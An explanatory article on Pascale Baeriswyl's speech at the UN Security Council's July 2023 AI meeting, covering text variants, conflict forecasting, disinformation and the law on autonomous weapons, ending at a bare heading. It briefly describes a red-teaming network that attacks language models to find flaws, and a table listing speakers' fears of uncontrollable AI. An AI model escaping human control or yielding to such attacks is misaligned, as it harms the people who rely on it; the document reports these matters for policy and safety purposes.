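# Pascale Baeriswyl's statement at the UN Security Council's first meeting on artificial intelligence, 18 July 2023

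## The meeting of 18 July 2023 and what Baeriswyl said

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). Pascale Baeriswyl, Switzerland's ambassador to the UN, spoke for her country, which then held one of the ten elected two-year seats on the fifteen-member Council. She argued that AI can and must serve peace, that existing international law already applies to it, and that the Council should monitor its development but follow the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework. All 193 member states have one vote each in the General Assembly.

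### The meeting

The presidency of the Security Council changes hands every month, and the state that holds it can choose a subject for the Council to discuss. The United Kingdom held it in July 2023 and chose AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, linked the choice to a wider British campaign that was to include a summit on AI safety later that year. The Council had already held formal meetings on related subjects, covering cybersecurity and peacekeeping technology in 2021 and technology and security in 2022. Members had also raised AI in Arria-formula meetings, which are informal gatherings outside the official programme where they hear outside speakers. The July meeting was the first formal one about AI alone.

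The meeting was a high-level briefing, in which invited speakers address the Council before members make statements. Security Council Report expected no outcome, and the meeting closed without a resolution or a presidential statement (a text that all members agree on and the president issues, with less legal weight than a resolution). The reference text for the speeches is the meeting record, S/PV.9381, published in English as the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), which translates speeches given in other languages.

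The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, sent round a concept note, S/2023/528, to guide the discussion. On the hopeful side it covers better conflict analysis and early warning, support for mediators, real-time monitoring of ceasefires, more accurate mine clearance, and forecasts of where people will flee, which the UN refugee agency was already attempting under the name Project Jetson. The risks range from cyberattacks and deepfakes to help with the design of weapons of mass destruction. Woodward then put three questions to the members:

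- How can they promote the safe and responsible development of AI and still use it for sustainable development?
- How can AI strengthen the UN's own tools for peace and security, and what protection might peace operations need against its effects?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

Three people briefed the Council before the members spoke. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a new UN entity to help govern AI and for a legally binding instrument to ban, by 2026, lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control. Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked governments not to leave the development of AI to private companies and to invest in ways of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities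 and flaws. Yi Zeng, of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked for human control over all AI-enabled weapons and suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI. At the start of July, Security Council Report had expected Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee to brief the Council, rather than Clark and Zeng.

James Cleverly, then British Foreign Secretary, chaired the meeting and gave the first national statement. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates, which had also sent members of their governments, spoke next, followed by China, the United States and Brazil. Baeriswyl spoke eighth of the fifteen Council members. The meeting, including the briefings, lasted two hours and ten minutes.

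### Pascale Baeriswyl

Baeriswyl had led the Swiss mission to the UN in New York since 26 June 2020. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl*, she was State Secretary of that department from 2016 to 2020 and the first woman to head the Swiss diplomatic service. Earlier, she ran the New York mission's political team from 2008 to 2013 and then became vice-director of the department's Directorate of International Law.

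Switzerland's first term on the Council lasted from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2024. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl* (2025), a later version of her biography, confirms that Baeriswyl represented the country throughout and presided over the Council in May 2023 and October 2024. She has since left New York for the Council of Europe. Swissinfo's *Swiss ambassador to UN appointed to Council of Europe* described the move as a regular transfer, with Frank Grütter as her successor at the UN. She presented her credentials in Strasbourg on 2 September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Courtesy visit from Ambassador Pascale BAERISWYL* (2026).

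### The speech

Baeriswyl spoke in French, apart from two quotations in English. The first, right after she thanked the briefers, was from Ameca, a humanoid robot built by the British company Engineered Arts. Ameca had told a journalist that "thousands of robots like me" would sooner or later be working in the world and "making a difference".

The occasion was the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, which Switzerland organised with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. On 7 July, eleven days before the Council met, the summit closed with a press conference at which nine humanoid robots took questions. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* describes the exchanges as spontaneous and unscripted. According to the footage notes in UNifeed's *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), the moderator announced a demonstration of what such robots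 can do and "perhaps the limitations". *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, gives Ameca's words as "robots just like me", so Baeriswyl's quotation omits one word but is otherwise accurate.

A language model generated Ameca's words. The robot's creator, Will Jackson, told Taylor (2023, *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*) that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about two seconds to process a question and assemble a plausible answer. He added that such models have no emotions and no intentions, good or bad.

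Baeriswyl then turned from the robot to her main claim. She said that AI can be a challenge because it is fast and seems to know everything, but that it "can and must also serve peace and security". She connected this with the New Agenda for Peace, Secretary-General Guterres's forthcoming policy brief on peace and security. He presented the brief on 20 July as his main contribution on the subject to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of UN member states planned for 2024, according to *A New Agenda for Peace*, a web page of the UN Liaison Office for Peace and Security (UNLOPS). Its proposals on AI include the treaty against autonomous weapons that he had described to the Council and, according to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General's Policy Brief*, the regulation of all other types of autonomous weapons.

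Baeriswyl then said it was up to the members whether AI would benefit or harm humankind, and that they should work closely with researchers. She gave two Swiss examples: an analysis tool that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich (ETH Zurich) was developing for the UN's crisis centre, and the Swiss Call for Trust & Transparency, in which academics, companies and diplomats look for practical answers to the risks of AI.

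Baeriswyl said that the Council, too, had to counter those risks. She mentioned cyberoperations and disinformation, but elaborated only on disinformation. She said that false narratives erode people's trust in their governments and in peace missions, which the UN sends to countries in or emerging from conflict. AI makes disinformation worse, but it can also help detect false narratives and hate speech. Woodward, speaking for Britain, had already raised the same worry, citing a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety.

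How, then, to have the benefits and keep the risks small? Baeriswyl made three proposals.

She first asked for a common framework shared by everyone who develops or applies AI: governments, businesses, civil society and research organisations. She said that AI "does not exist in a normative vacuum" and that existing international law applies to it. She named three parts of that law. The Charter of the United Nations is the organisation's founding treaty and, among other things, restricts when states may use force. International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not fighting. Human rights law sets out what states owe to the people under their authority. She said Switzerland supports all UN processes that reaffirm and clarify how international law applies to AI and, for lethal autonomous weapons, processes that develop prohibitions and restrictions. States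 have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that Baeriswyl did not name.

Her second proposal was that AI must be "human-centred". She said that ethical and inclusive considerations should guide its development, deployment and use, and that governments, companies and individuals should all remain clearly responsible and accountable. Here she used her other English quotation, Zeng's demand that AI should never pretend to be human. Zeng had found it misleading that dialogue systems use phrases such as "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. The Ameca line that Baeriswyl quoted at the start of her statement opens with a similar phrase, "I believe".

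The third proposal concerned equality. Baeriswyl saw AI's relatively early stage of development as a chance to ensure inclusion and counter discriminatory stereotypes. She argued that an AI system is only as good and reliable as the data it receives. If the data contain prejudices, for example about gender, or do not represent the environment in which the system operates, it will give bad advice on peace and security. She said developers and users, inside and outside government, had a duty to prevent this.

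She then turned to the Council's own tasks. She said it should proactively monitor developments in AI and the threat they may pose to peace, and follow the General Assembly's results on the legal framework. It should also use its powers to ensure that AI serves peace, for instance by encouraging peace missions and the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General, to use the technology innovatively and responsibly.

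Baeriswyl ended by saying that her delegation had used AI for a debate on trust during the Swiss presidency in May 2023, and for an exhibition on digital dilemmas with the International Committee of the Red Cross. She did not explain what the AI had done on either occasion, but said that it had shown an impressive potential to serve peace. Switzerland therefore wanted "AI for Good" to become an integral part of the New Agenda for Peace.

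### The versions of the text

The speech exists in several versions, and they do not quite agree. The Swiss mission issued Baeriswyl's *Briefing sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) with the French original and an "unofficial translation" into English. UN translators made their own English version for the meeting record. The main differences are these:

| Passage | Mission's French | Mission's unofficial English | Meeting record in English |
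|---|---|---|---|
| AI and peace | "peut et doit aussi servir la paix et la sécurité" | "can and must serve peace" | "can and must also serve peace and security" |
| The ETH Zurich tool | "pourra explorer" | "could explore" | "will explore" |
| AI and disinformation | "Si elle accentue" | "While it can accentuate" | "While it accentuates" |
| Who is accountable | "les Etats", companies, individuals | "states", companies, individuals | "Governments", companies, individuals |
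| Zeng's words | "never pretend to be human" (in English) | "never pretend to be human" | "never, ever pretend to be human" |

The most important difference is in the first row, where the French and the record both include "also" and "security" and the mission's English has neither. The word "also" sets the service of peace beside the challenge that AI presents. The mission's version is closer to a slogan without it, and that is the version that spread. The mission's English is also milder than the French on disinformation, saying that AI "can" make the problem worse, while Baeriswyl said that it does.

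The English version of the record renders the Swiss Call for Trust & Transparency as "a call for a trust and transparency initiative", so a reader could miss that this is a name. The French record, UN Security Council (2023), keeps the name. According to a notice on the English record, corrections should be submitted "to the original languages only", so it is worth checking the French wherever the exact wording matters. The larger claims, that existing law applies and that the Council should be guided by the General Assembly, are the same in all the full versions.

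The two summaries need more care. The UN press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, follows the mission's English and covers only the first part of the speech, up to the two Swiss projects. It omits the three proposals and the Council's tasks.

The Swiss press summary on the website A Plus for Peace (2023) covers the three proposals, but leaves out the deference to the General Assembly and attributes to Switzerland several points that Baeriswyl did not make. According to the summary, Switzerland sees uses for AI in early warning, conflict prevention, mediation and peacebuilding. None of these uses is in the speech, but they all appear in the British concept note, in the same order and nearly the same words. The summary also says that Switzerland asks for AI to be transparent about how it works and which data it uses,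 but in the speech the word "transparency" occurs only in the name of the Swiss Call.

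## What AI can do for peace, and which dangers count

Baeriswyl's best example of AI for peace was the analysis tool that ETH Zurich was developing for the UN's crisis centre. She said it would be used to explore what AI can do for peacekeeping, above all for protecting civilians and peacekeepers. Peace missions have few people to cover large areas. If their analysts could predict even modestly better than guesswork where attacks were likely in the coming weeks, commanders could save lives by moving patrols, rerouting convoys or warning residents.

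### The ETH Zurich tool

The university's Center for Security Studies and the UN Operations and Crisis Centre began the research in 2021, according to Heilprin's *Peering into the future of conflict prevention with predictive peacebuilding* (2025). The research uses peacekeepers' own records of incidents. NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, describes a UN database for such records, SAGE, in which military, police and civilian staff log events around them.

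A deep-learning model then looks for patterns in the records. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. According to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 GenAI examples show the power of science diplomacy* (2025), the ETH researchers adapted techniques from computer vision to predict conflict events in the short term. The records can be pictured as a film in which each month is a frame and each square on a map is a pixel that gets brighter as peacekeepers report more incidents there. The network learns from the old frames and estimates the next one, and an analyst weighs the estimate against what they know about the area. The researchers eventually want a platform on which experts and models make forecasts together.

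The project is still running, apparently as research. Baeriswyl called the tool a prototype in July 2023, and so did Zwinggi (2024) six months later, in *How Switzerland can take the lead in responsible AI development*. Between those two statements, the UN and ETH signed a wider cooperation agreement. The ETH Zurich Foundation's *For technology-based social innovation* (2024) lists the tool among "existing and planned projects", and ETH Zurich's *UN-ETH Partnership gaining momentum* (2025) still mentions conflict forecasting as joint work with the UN. None of these accounts reports how accurate the forecasts are or names a mission that uses them. The accounts come from the university and from people who promote Swiss research, so they would probably have mentioned a success.

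Baeriswyl could have cited as an example a finished project, an algorithm that sorts public data on violence according to international legal norms. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Swiss Data Science Centre had completed it two months before her speech. Terry and Dany (2023), who work for the ICRC, expected the algorithm to deepen the organisation's understanding of how armed forces and armed groups behave.

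### How well models forecast violence

Violence tends to recur where it has recently occurred, and *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) bases its forecasts on that pattern alone. It models monthly records of past violence in areas within a country using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a curve to scattered observations and estimates how uncertain the curve is. The curves capture long-term and short-term trends and the spread of violence to neighbouring areas. Other machine-learning models then turn them into forecasts. The paper justifies relying on past violence by citing earlier research in which violence in and around a place was consistently the strongest predictor.

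*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) is closer to the ETH approach. Its neural network forecasts three kinds of violence: fighting that involves a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. It makes monthly forecasts for each square of a fine grid, up to 36 months ahead.

A forecast that looks far ahead is not necessarily accurate, and accuracy is easy to misread. Suppose that violence will occur next month in 100 of 10,000 squares on a map. A forecast of calm everywhere would be 99 per cent correct but useless. Predicting that next month will look like this month works much better and takes almost no effort. A new model should therefore be judged only by how much it improves on that simple rule. It is most valuable where the rule fails, when violence first breaks out in a place that had been quiet. There is some hope of predicting such outbreaks, since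 Heilprin reports that machine-learning analysis of newspaper text can predict the onset of conflict in previously peaceful countries.

The same test applies to a model that the UN's Global Service Centre developed with the Spanish business school Esade. The centre's *Towards a Conflict Early-Warning System* states that the model's monthly warnings for the Central African Republic "proved accurate". That is encouraging, but violence there has recurred for years, so the simple rule would often have been right too.

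A wrong forecast can be hard to recognise. Suppose a model predicts an attack, the mission sends troops, and no attack follows. The forecast may have been wrong, or the troops may have prevented the attack. Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025), who write for the forecasting system VIEWS, hope to tell the two cases apart using the UN's new Peace and Security Data Hub, which publishes data on what peace operations do and where. For now, the evidence supports using forecasts to decide which districts an analyst should look at first, but not acting on them without the analyst's review.

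### Gaps in the data

Baeriswyl's warning about unrepresentative data applies to the tool she praised. Suppose two districts each have 20 attacks in a month. Patrols reach the first district and record 18 of them. The road to the second is impassable, so the mission hears of only two. A model trained on these records will rate the first district as nine times more violent, although the two are equally dangerous. Commanders who trust the rating will send more patrols to the first district, where they will record more incidents, which will then go into the training data for the next version of the model.

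Ordinary testing would not expose the mistake, because testers compare forecasts with later records that have the same gap. If past violence is the strongest predictor, then unreported past violence harms the forecasts more than any other missing information.

NUPI makes the best case for optimism. It argues that poor data has held conflict prediction back and that the UN has a strong advantage because its staff collect detailed records on the ground. The UN has that advantage only where it has staff, and the example above concerns places where it has none. In a report for the United Nations University (2023), the anthropologist Eduardo Albrecht agreed with earlier writers that experts who know the context would have to correct the models. Heilprin also quotes his warning about "inconsistencies in the quality of data across space and time". Data from outside the UN may not fill the gaps either.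 At a 2025 symposium on early warning, a panel warned that the world's data systems were becoming more fragmented, according to Bundeswehr University Munich (2025).

Baeriswyl said developers and users have a duty to prevent such errors. That duty has little formal backing in UN missions. The UN has no unified, binding policy on AI in peacekeeping, only strategies and guidelines, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations* (2025), from DKI APCSS, a security studies centre of the US Department of Defense.

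### The Swiss Call and Switzerland's own use of AI

The second project in the speech, the Swiss Call for Trust & Transparency, is about the safety of AI in general. The Swiss foreign ministry and the ETH AI Center run it. Baeriswyl said that Switzerland had "recently launched" it, while Zwinggi dates the official launch to the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2024. That month, the project started a pilot network for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

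According to Microsoft (2024), one of twelve organisations that had joined by then, companies describe how they use language models and what could go wrong. Researchers led by Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Carmela Troncoso of EPFL in Lausanne then attack the models. Members see the results first so that they can fix the flaws before the public learns of them, and all results go into a shared database of attacks and defences. The network looks for biased or false content, help with malware, copyright violations and harmful advice. Some of these problems matter for peace, but the members included an insurer and a drug company, and nothing in the plan was specific to conflict.

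At the same Davos meeting, the foreign ministry, ETH and EPFL launched a related initiative, the International Computation and AI Network of Excellence (ICAIN). According to the Swiss FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), ICAIN gives researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers, and its first three pilot projects were to help African farmers cope with climate change. Its purpose is different, so it is not really a successor, but it has since come closer to the concerns of the Swiss Call. In 2026 it helped an EPFL laboratory and the UN's computing centre test the safety of openly available language models for use in the UN system.

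Visitors to *Digital Dilemmas*, the exhibition for which Switzerland used AI during its presidency in May 2023, had to make the choices that civilians and aid workers face in a war. The Swiss government's *Digital Dilemmas* (2023) gives as examples how much personal data to collect as an aid worker and whom to trust with your digital identity as a civilian. The ICRC had just updated the exhibition to include deepfakes. At the opening, according to Club of Mozambique, the Swiss president, Alain Berset, warned that malicious use of AI can lead to more violence. The exhibition was mostly about the harm that digital technology can do, though it may well have used AI impressively, as Baeriswyl suggested.

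A later project is a better example. The Council met for about 600 hours in 2023, and its official records are long PDF files that can take several weeks to appear. Large missions can send someone to take notes, but small ones often cannot. Switzerland therefore worked with DiploFoundation, a non-profit it had founded with Malta, to use AI to report on ten Council meetings held between January 2023 and October 2024. According to the Swiss government, the partners trained the foundation's system, DiploGPT, on the transcripts of about 20 meetings and on the New Agenda for Peace. Each report contains a transcript, summaries by speaker and by theme, a diagram of how the topics connect, and answers to set questions. A chatbot answers questions about all ten meetings.

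The benefit is real but modest, and users have to check the results. Diplo Foundation's *Unlocking UN Security Council meetings with AI* warns that the reports may contain errors and recommends comparing them with the official record. The meeting of 18 July 2023 is one of the ten meetings covered, and the heading of Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* gives its time as 9:00 to 17:00. The official record says it ended at 12:15, although a person, rather than the AI, may have entered the times in the heading.

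### Disinformation

Neither Baeriswyl nor anyone else at the meeting offered evidence on whether AI does more to spread disinformation or to detect it.

The French ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, was the most specific about the harm. He said generative AI makes it cheap to spread artificial content in bulk and to tailor each message to its recipient. He pointed to disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic, where the UN had peacekeepers, but did not say AI had produced them.

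Disinformation is hard to detect because most of what people post is not disinformation. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts in a mission's area are false, and that a detector judges 95 per cent of both true and false posts correctly. It will flag 950 false posts and 4,950 true ones. About five out of six flagged posts are true, so someone who knows the language and the place has to sort them. A mission that automatically denounced every flagged post would damage the trust it wanted to protect. Looking for signs of machine-made text does not solve this, since people can write lies by hand and an aid agency can use AI to translate a true warning.

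Switzerland's own work on detection was at an early stage when it left the Council. *L'intelligence artificielle et le maintien de la paix et de la sécurité* (2024), the Swiss FDFA's statement to a Council meeting that December, mentions a partnership with the UN refugee agency against disinformation and hate speech, in which Switzerland was still exploring how AI could help.

### The dangers that other speakers named

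Most members shared Baeriswyl's hopes, and early warning was the benefit they mentioned most. Ghana made the strongest claim, saying that AI used to gauge Libyans' reactions to policies had helped improve Libya's place in the Global Peace Index. The UN did hold large AI-assisted consultations in Libya, as Heilprin describes, but Libya's rise in the index does not show that the consultations caused it.

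Two members questioned how far AI is a matter of peace and security. Brazil thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology primarily as a security issue, but wanted the Council to stay vigilant and ready to respond to incidents involving AI. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, went further, calling attempts to link AI in general to threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He said that AI agreed with him, although the AI-generated answer he had just read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats to peace.

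The speakers differed more on the dangers. The record of the UN Security Council meeting contains several that are far graver than those Baeriswyl discussed:

| Speaker | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Guterres | Mass death through malicious use; "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", of which AI's creators had warned |
| Clark | Misuse, for example to make biological weapons; unpredictable behaviour that developers do not foresee |
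| Zeng | Human extinction, from both near-term and long-term AI |
| United Kingdom | Help for states and others seeking weapons of mass destruction |
| Mozambique | Models beyond their creators' understanding and control, with possibly catastrophic outcomes |
| China | AI running away "like a wild horse"; humans must be able to press pause |
| Brazil | New poisons and pathogens; a link between AI and nuclear weapons |
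| Ecuador | The alignment problem: how to ensure that AI serves people and does not destroy them |
| Albania | Advanced biological weapons; systems that their own designers do not fully understand |
| Switzerland | Cyberoperations, disinformation, biased or unrepresentative data |

Zeng warned in his briefing that humanity had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans. Baeriswyl quoted a different line, that AI should never pretend to be human. Zeng was talking about chatbots that say "I", but she used the line to support human-centred AI in general. Anyone can check whether a chatbot meets Zeng's design rule, but a system could meet it and still violate Baeriswyl's broader principle about ethics and responsibility.

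Baeriswyl did not mention human extinction or weapons of mass destruction, but this does not show that Switzerland dismissed these graver dangers. She had a few minutes to speak, and she gave cyberoperations and disinformation only as an example. The United States, France, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Malta, Gabon and Russia did not mention extinction or weapons of mass destruction either.

Later statements are better evidence, because they show whether the omission lasted. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations' *Intelligence artificielle et paix et sécurité internationales* (2025), for a Council debate that September, warns that AI-based decisions can be too fast for human control, that relying too much on AI in the use of force is dangerous, and that undetected bias can impair the judgement of those responsible. This is closer to Clark's concern about unpredictable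 systems. But neither this statement nor the one of December 2024 mentions extinction or weapons of mass destruction. Switzerland seems to have chosen to spend its time in the Council on dangers that civilians, soldiers and peace missions already face or soon will. It has not told the Council in any of the three statements how likely it thinks the other dangers are.

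## Whether existing international law is enough

Baeriswyl held that existing international law applies to AI and that the UN should clarify how. She also wanted new "prohibitions and restrictions" on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not say whether these should be legally binding, as Guterres had asked them to be. Her position on weapons was not new. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, had promised in its arms control strategy for 2022 to 2025 to play a more active part in developing norms for such technologies.

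The argument for her general claim is that the rules she named govern what people do, whatever tool they use. If new technology fell outside existing rules, a state could evade any rule by inventing a new tool. The UN Charter forbids a state to invade its neighbour, whether it plans the invasion on paper or with software. A government that jails people for their opinions violates human rights law, whether an informer or an algorithm identified them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons, holding that the main rules of humanitarian law applied to them even though the rules were older.

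But an officer may know that a rule applies and still not know what it requires.

### An army that uses AI to propose targets

Suppose an army feeds drone video and intercepted radio signals into an AI system, which proposes 100 buildings a day as enemy command posts. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, and the air force bombs the approved ones. One of the proposed buildings is a block of flats with a transmitter on the roof.

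The rule of distinction allows the army to attack only fighters and military objectives. A block of flats becomes a military objective if the enemy directs its forces from there and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the army must presume that the building is civilian. The system gives only a score. If it is right nine times out of ten, ten of the day's 100 buildings are not command posts. The transmitter may belong to a taxi company, for example. In the views on military AI that it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, Switzerland warned that a system may recognise objects from its training data, but that the law also requires understanding context and making value judgements, which are much harder for AI.

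The rule of precaution requires the army to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. An officer who works through 100 proposals in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. The law sets no minimum time, so whether that is enough depends on what else the army could have done, such as assigning more officers or sending another drone. If the army could easily have checked again and did not, it has broken the rule, however high the score was.

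Suppose a building is a command post and forty civilians live in it. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. AI may well estimate the number of residents better than an officer can, and Switzerland hopes that such uses will protect civilians. But no measurement can settle what counts as "excessive". Programmers could set a fixed limit of acceptable deaths for each type of target, but if the limit is too generous, the system will repeat the mistake in every attack it proposes. Switzerland warned that permissive readings of the law, once built into a system's design or training data, could gradually undermine the protection of civilians.

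Finally, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare. The targeting system doesn't fire anything, so the army may argue that the system needs no review. The system also changes whenever engineers retrain it, so a review may be out of date within months. Switzerland therefore wants armed forces to validate and formally approve modified systems again. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

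The example supports Baeriswyl's general claim, because existing law covers each step and the army cannot excuse a bad strike by saying that the machine proposed it. It would still help if states agreed on how much checking is enough and which software needs a review. Baeriswyl offered to support this kind of clarification.

### Who answers for the company

The example leaves out the company that sold the system. Humanitarian law binds states and other parties to a conflict, such as rebel groups. Individuals can commit war crimes, including company staff who knowingly help. But if the company merely exaggerated how accurate the system is in cities, the army would still be responsible for its strikes, while any claim against the company would depend on a country's domestic law. Human rights treaties similarly oblige states to protect people from abuse by companies, largely by passing and enforcing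 laws.

Baeriswyl demanded that clear responsibility be "maintained" for governments, companies and individuals, as if it already existed for all of them. The law she had just named provides it for governments and, in part, for individuals. Holding companies responsible requires domestic legislation or new international rules. This gap matters because, as Clark told the Council, companies have the computers, data and money to build the most powerful systems. Switzerland acknowledged in 2025 that companies and research institutions are the main actors in AI, but concluded only that they should take part in the talks.

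The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation where Baeriswyl now represents her country, has since adopted a treaty that addresses part of the problem. France had told the Security Council in 2023 that it was working on AI rules at the Council of Europe. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and Switzerland signed it in March 2025. Its parties must apply its principles to their own authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the same obligations or address the risks by other means. How strictly the convention applies to most companies will therefore depend on each country's law. The convention also excludes national defence, so it would not protect the residents of the block of flats.

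### What the other members wanted

No Council member disputed that international law applies to AI, but members differed on what to add to it. The following table gives their positions according to the meeting record. "Not mentioned" does not mean that a state disagreed.

| Member | Existing international law | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | AI must strictly respect it | A legally binding framework for AI; a ban on autonomous weapons without sufficient human control |
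| Malta | Weapons must fully respect it | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons; a global agreement on common standards |
| Switzerland | Applies to AI | Prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons |
| Mozambique | Users of AI must respect the right to privacy | A treaty if credible evidence shows an existential risk |
| Brazil | Compliance is mandatory | Robust norms on autonomous weapons; meaningful human control |
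| United Arab Emirates | Applies, but states may need new strategies to apply it effectively | Commonly agreed rules, without overregulation |
| Albania | States must promote its application to AI | Improved and updated rules; safeguards |
| France | Future conflicts must respect humanitarian law | A framework for autonomous weapons under the CCW |
| Japan | Military AI should be based on it | Rules on autonomous weapons under the CCW |
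| United States | Military AI must comply with it | A political declaration on military AI |
| United Kingdom | AI should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights | Global governance that builds on existing initiatives |
| China | Not mentioned | Guiding principles; national systems suited to each country; no "autonomous machine killing" |
| Gabon | Not mentioned | A regulatory framework with control mechanisms |
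| Ghana | Not mentioned | Principles and frameworks; voluntary sharing of information |
| Russia | Not mentioned | No supranational oversight; agreements only between sovereign equals |

Only Ecuador asked outright for a legally binding framework for AI as a whole, arguing that ethical principles and responsible behaviour are indispensable but not sufficient. Mozambique's proposed treaty depended on evidence of danger, a condition that may be hard to apply because Mozambique did not say who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. If states wait until the danger is beyond doubt, it may be too late to negotiate.

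The United States proposed the main alternative to a treaty, a declaration under which states would keep military AI accountable to a human chain of command and take steps against unintended bias and accidents. Governments can endorse such a text quickly, without parliamentary ratification, but their commitment is not legally binding. The United Arab Emirates said that emerging countries need flexible regulation so that their own research and industry can grow.

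Switzerland stood between Ecuador and the United States. It wanted new rules where it saw a particular need and relied on existing law elsewhere.

### The General Assembly's answer

The General Assembly, whose lead Baeriswyl wanted the Council to follow, adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI on 24 December 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes it as the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. In the resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), member states noted the Council's July 2023 meeting and affirmed that international law applies, naming the same three parts of it as Baeriswyl had.

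But they affirmed less than she had. According to the resolution, international law applies "to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of AI in the military domain. Read strictly, this means only that the law applies where it applies, so states can agree on the wording while disagreeing about which matters the law governs. Everyone accepts that humanitarian law governs the attack on the block of flats. States have long disagreed about whether human rights law also protects the residents when a foreign army bombs them, and both sides can accept the resolution's wording.

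The resolution also expressly excludes civilian AI, while Baeriswyl had spoken of AI in general. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and most of this one encourages them to take steps such as assessing the effects of military AI and holding exchanges about it. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its following session, when it adopted a further resolution, 80/58.

Resolution 79/239 also invited states to submit their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. In its reply, the 2025 document used for the targeting example, Switzerland repeated almost word for word Baeriswyl's claim that AI does not develop in a "legal vacuum". It also went beyond her statement by supporting new international norms "where needed to address emerging risks and potential legal gaps" and calling for study of whether further rules are necessary, useful and feasible. Such rules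 might be national laws, international standards or instruments, or guidelines for military operations.

In 2023, Baeriswyl mentioned new prohibitions only for autonomous weapons. Two years later, Switzerland no longer assumed that clarifying existing law would be enough for the rest of military AI. The change is small because the reply does not identify any gap in the law. Still, it makes the Swiss position easier to defend, since a government can consistently hold that the law applies everywhere but is too vague in some places to protect anyone.

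### Autonomous weapons

If the army in the earlier example removes the officer who approves targets, its system finds a transmitter, selects the building and sends an armed drone without human approval. The law still places the duty on people, so the commander who activates the system must ensure that its attacks are lawful. But the commander must do so in advance, before anyone has looked at the buildings and without knowing how many people will be at home. Malta told the Council that machines cannot make the human-like decisions that distinction, proportionality and precaution require. The law does not require machines to make these decisions, but that answers Malta's concern only if the commander knows enough to make them instead.

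Switzerland set out its solution in May 2024, in a paper for the UN Secretary-General. Five months earlier it had been a lead sponsor of the Assembly's resolution 78/241 on these weapons. It favours a "two-tier approach", which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others:

- States would prohibit systems that are not reliable or predictable enough, systems whose effects they cannot limit as humanitarian law requires, and any others that they cannot use lawfully.
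- States would regulate the remaining systems by requiring human control and by limiting the weapons' parameters and where armed forces may deploy them.

A drone that hunts for transmitters across a city for a week would probably fall under the prohibition, while one that can attack only radar vehicles, in an empty stretch of desert and for one hour, would probably be legal but regulated.

The prohibition would add something to existing law, even though it mostly covers weapons that are already unlawful to use. Switzerland wants the rules to cover development as well as use, so that a state would have to stop before building the weapon. Common criteria would also help other governments challenge an army that reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the results.

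The ICRC wants rules that go clearly beyond existing law. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule allowing other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a block of flats that is a target only because of how the enemy is using it does not, so no autonomous weapon could attack it. The Swiss paper of 2024 contains neither proposal.

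Switzerland was also cautious about calling for legally binding rules. It only took note of the call by Guterres and the ICRC's president for a binding treaty by 2026, and it usually wrote of an "instrument", a word that covers both binding and non-binding texts. But it wanted states to develop and adopt provisions of humanitarian law, which suggests that it had binding rules in mind. The Swiss Mission in Geneva also says the country is convinced that an international instrument is needed.

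#### The talks in Geneva

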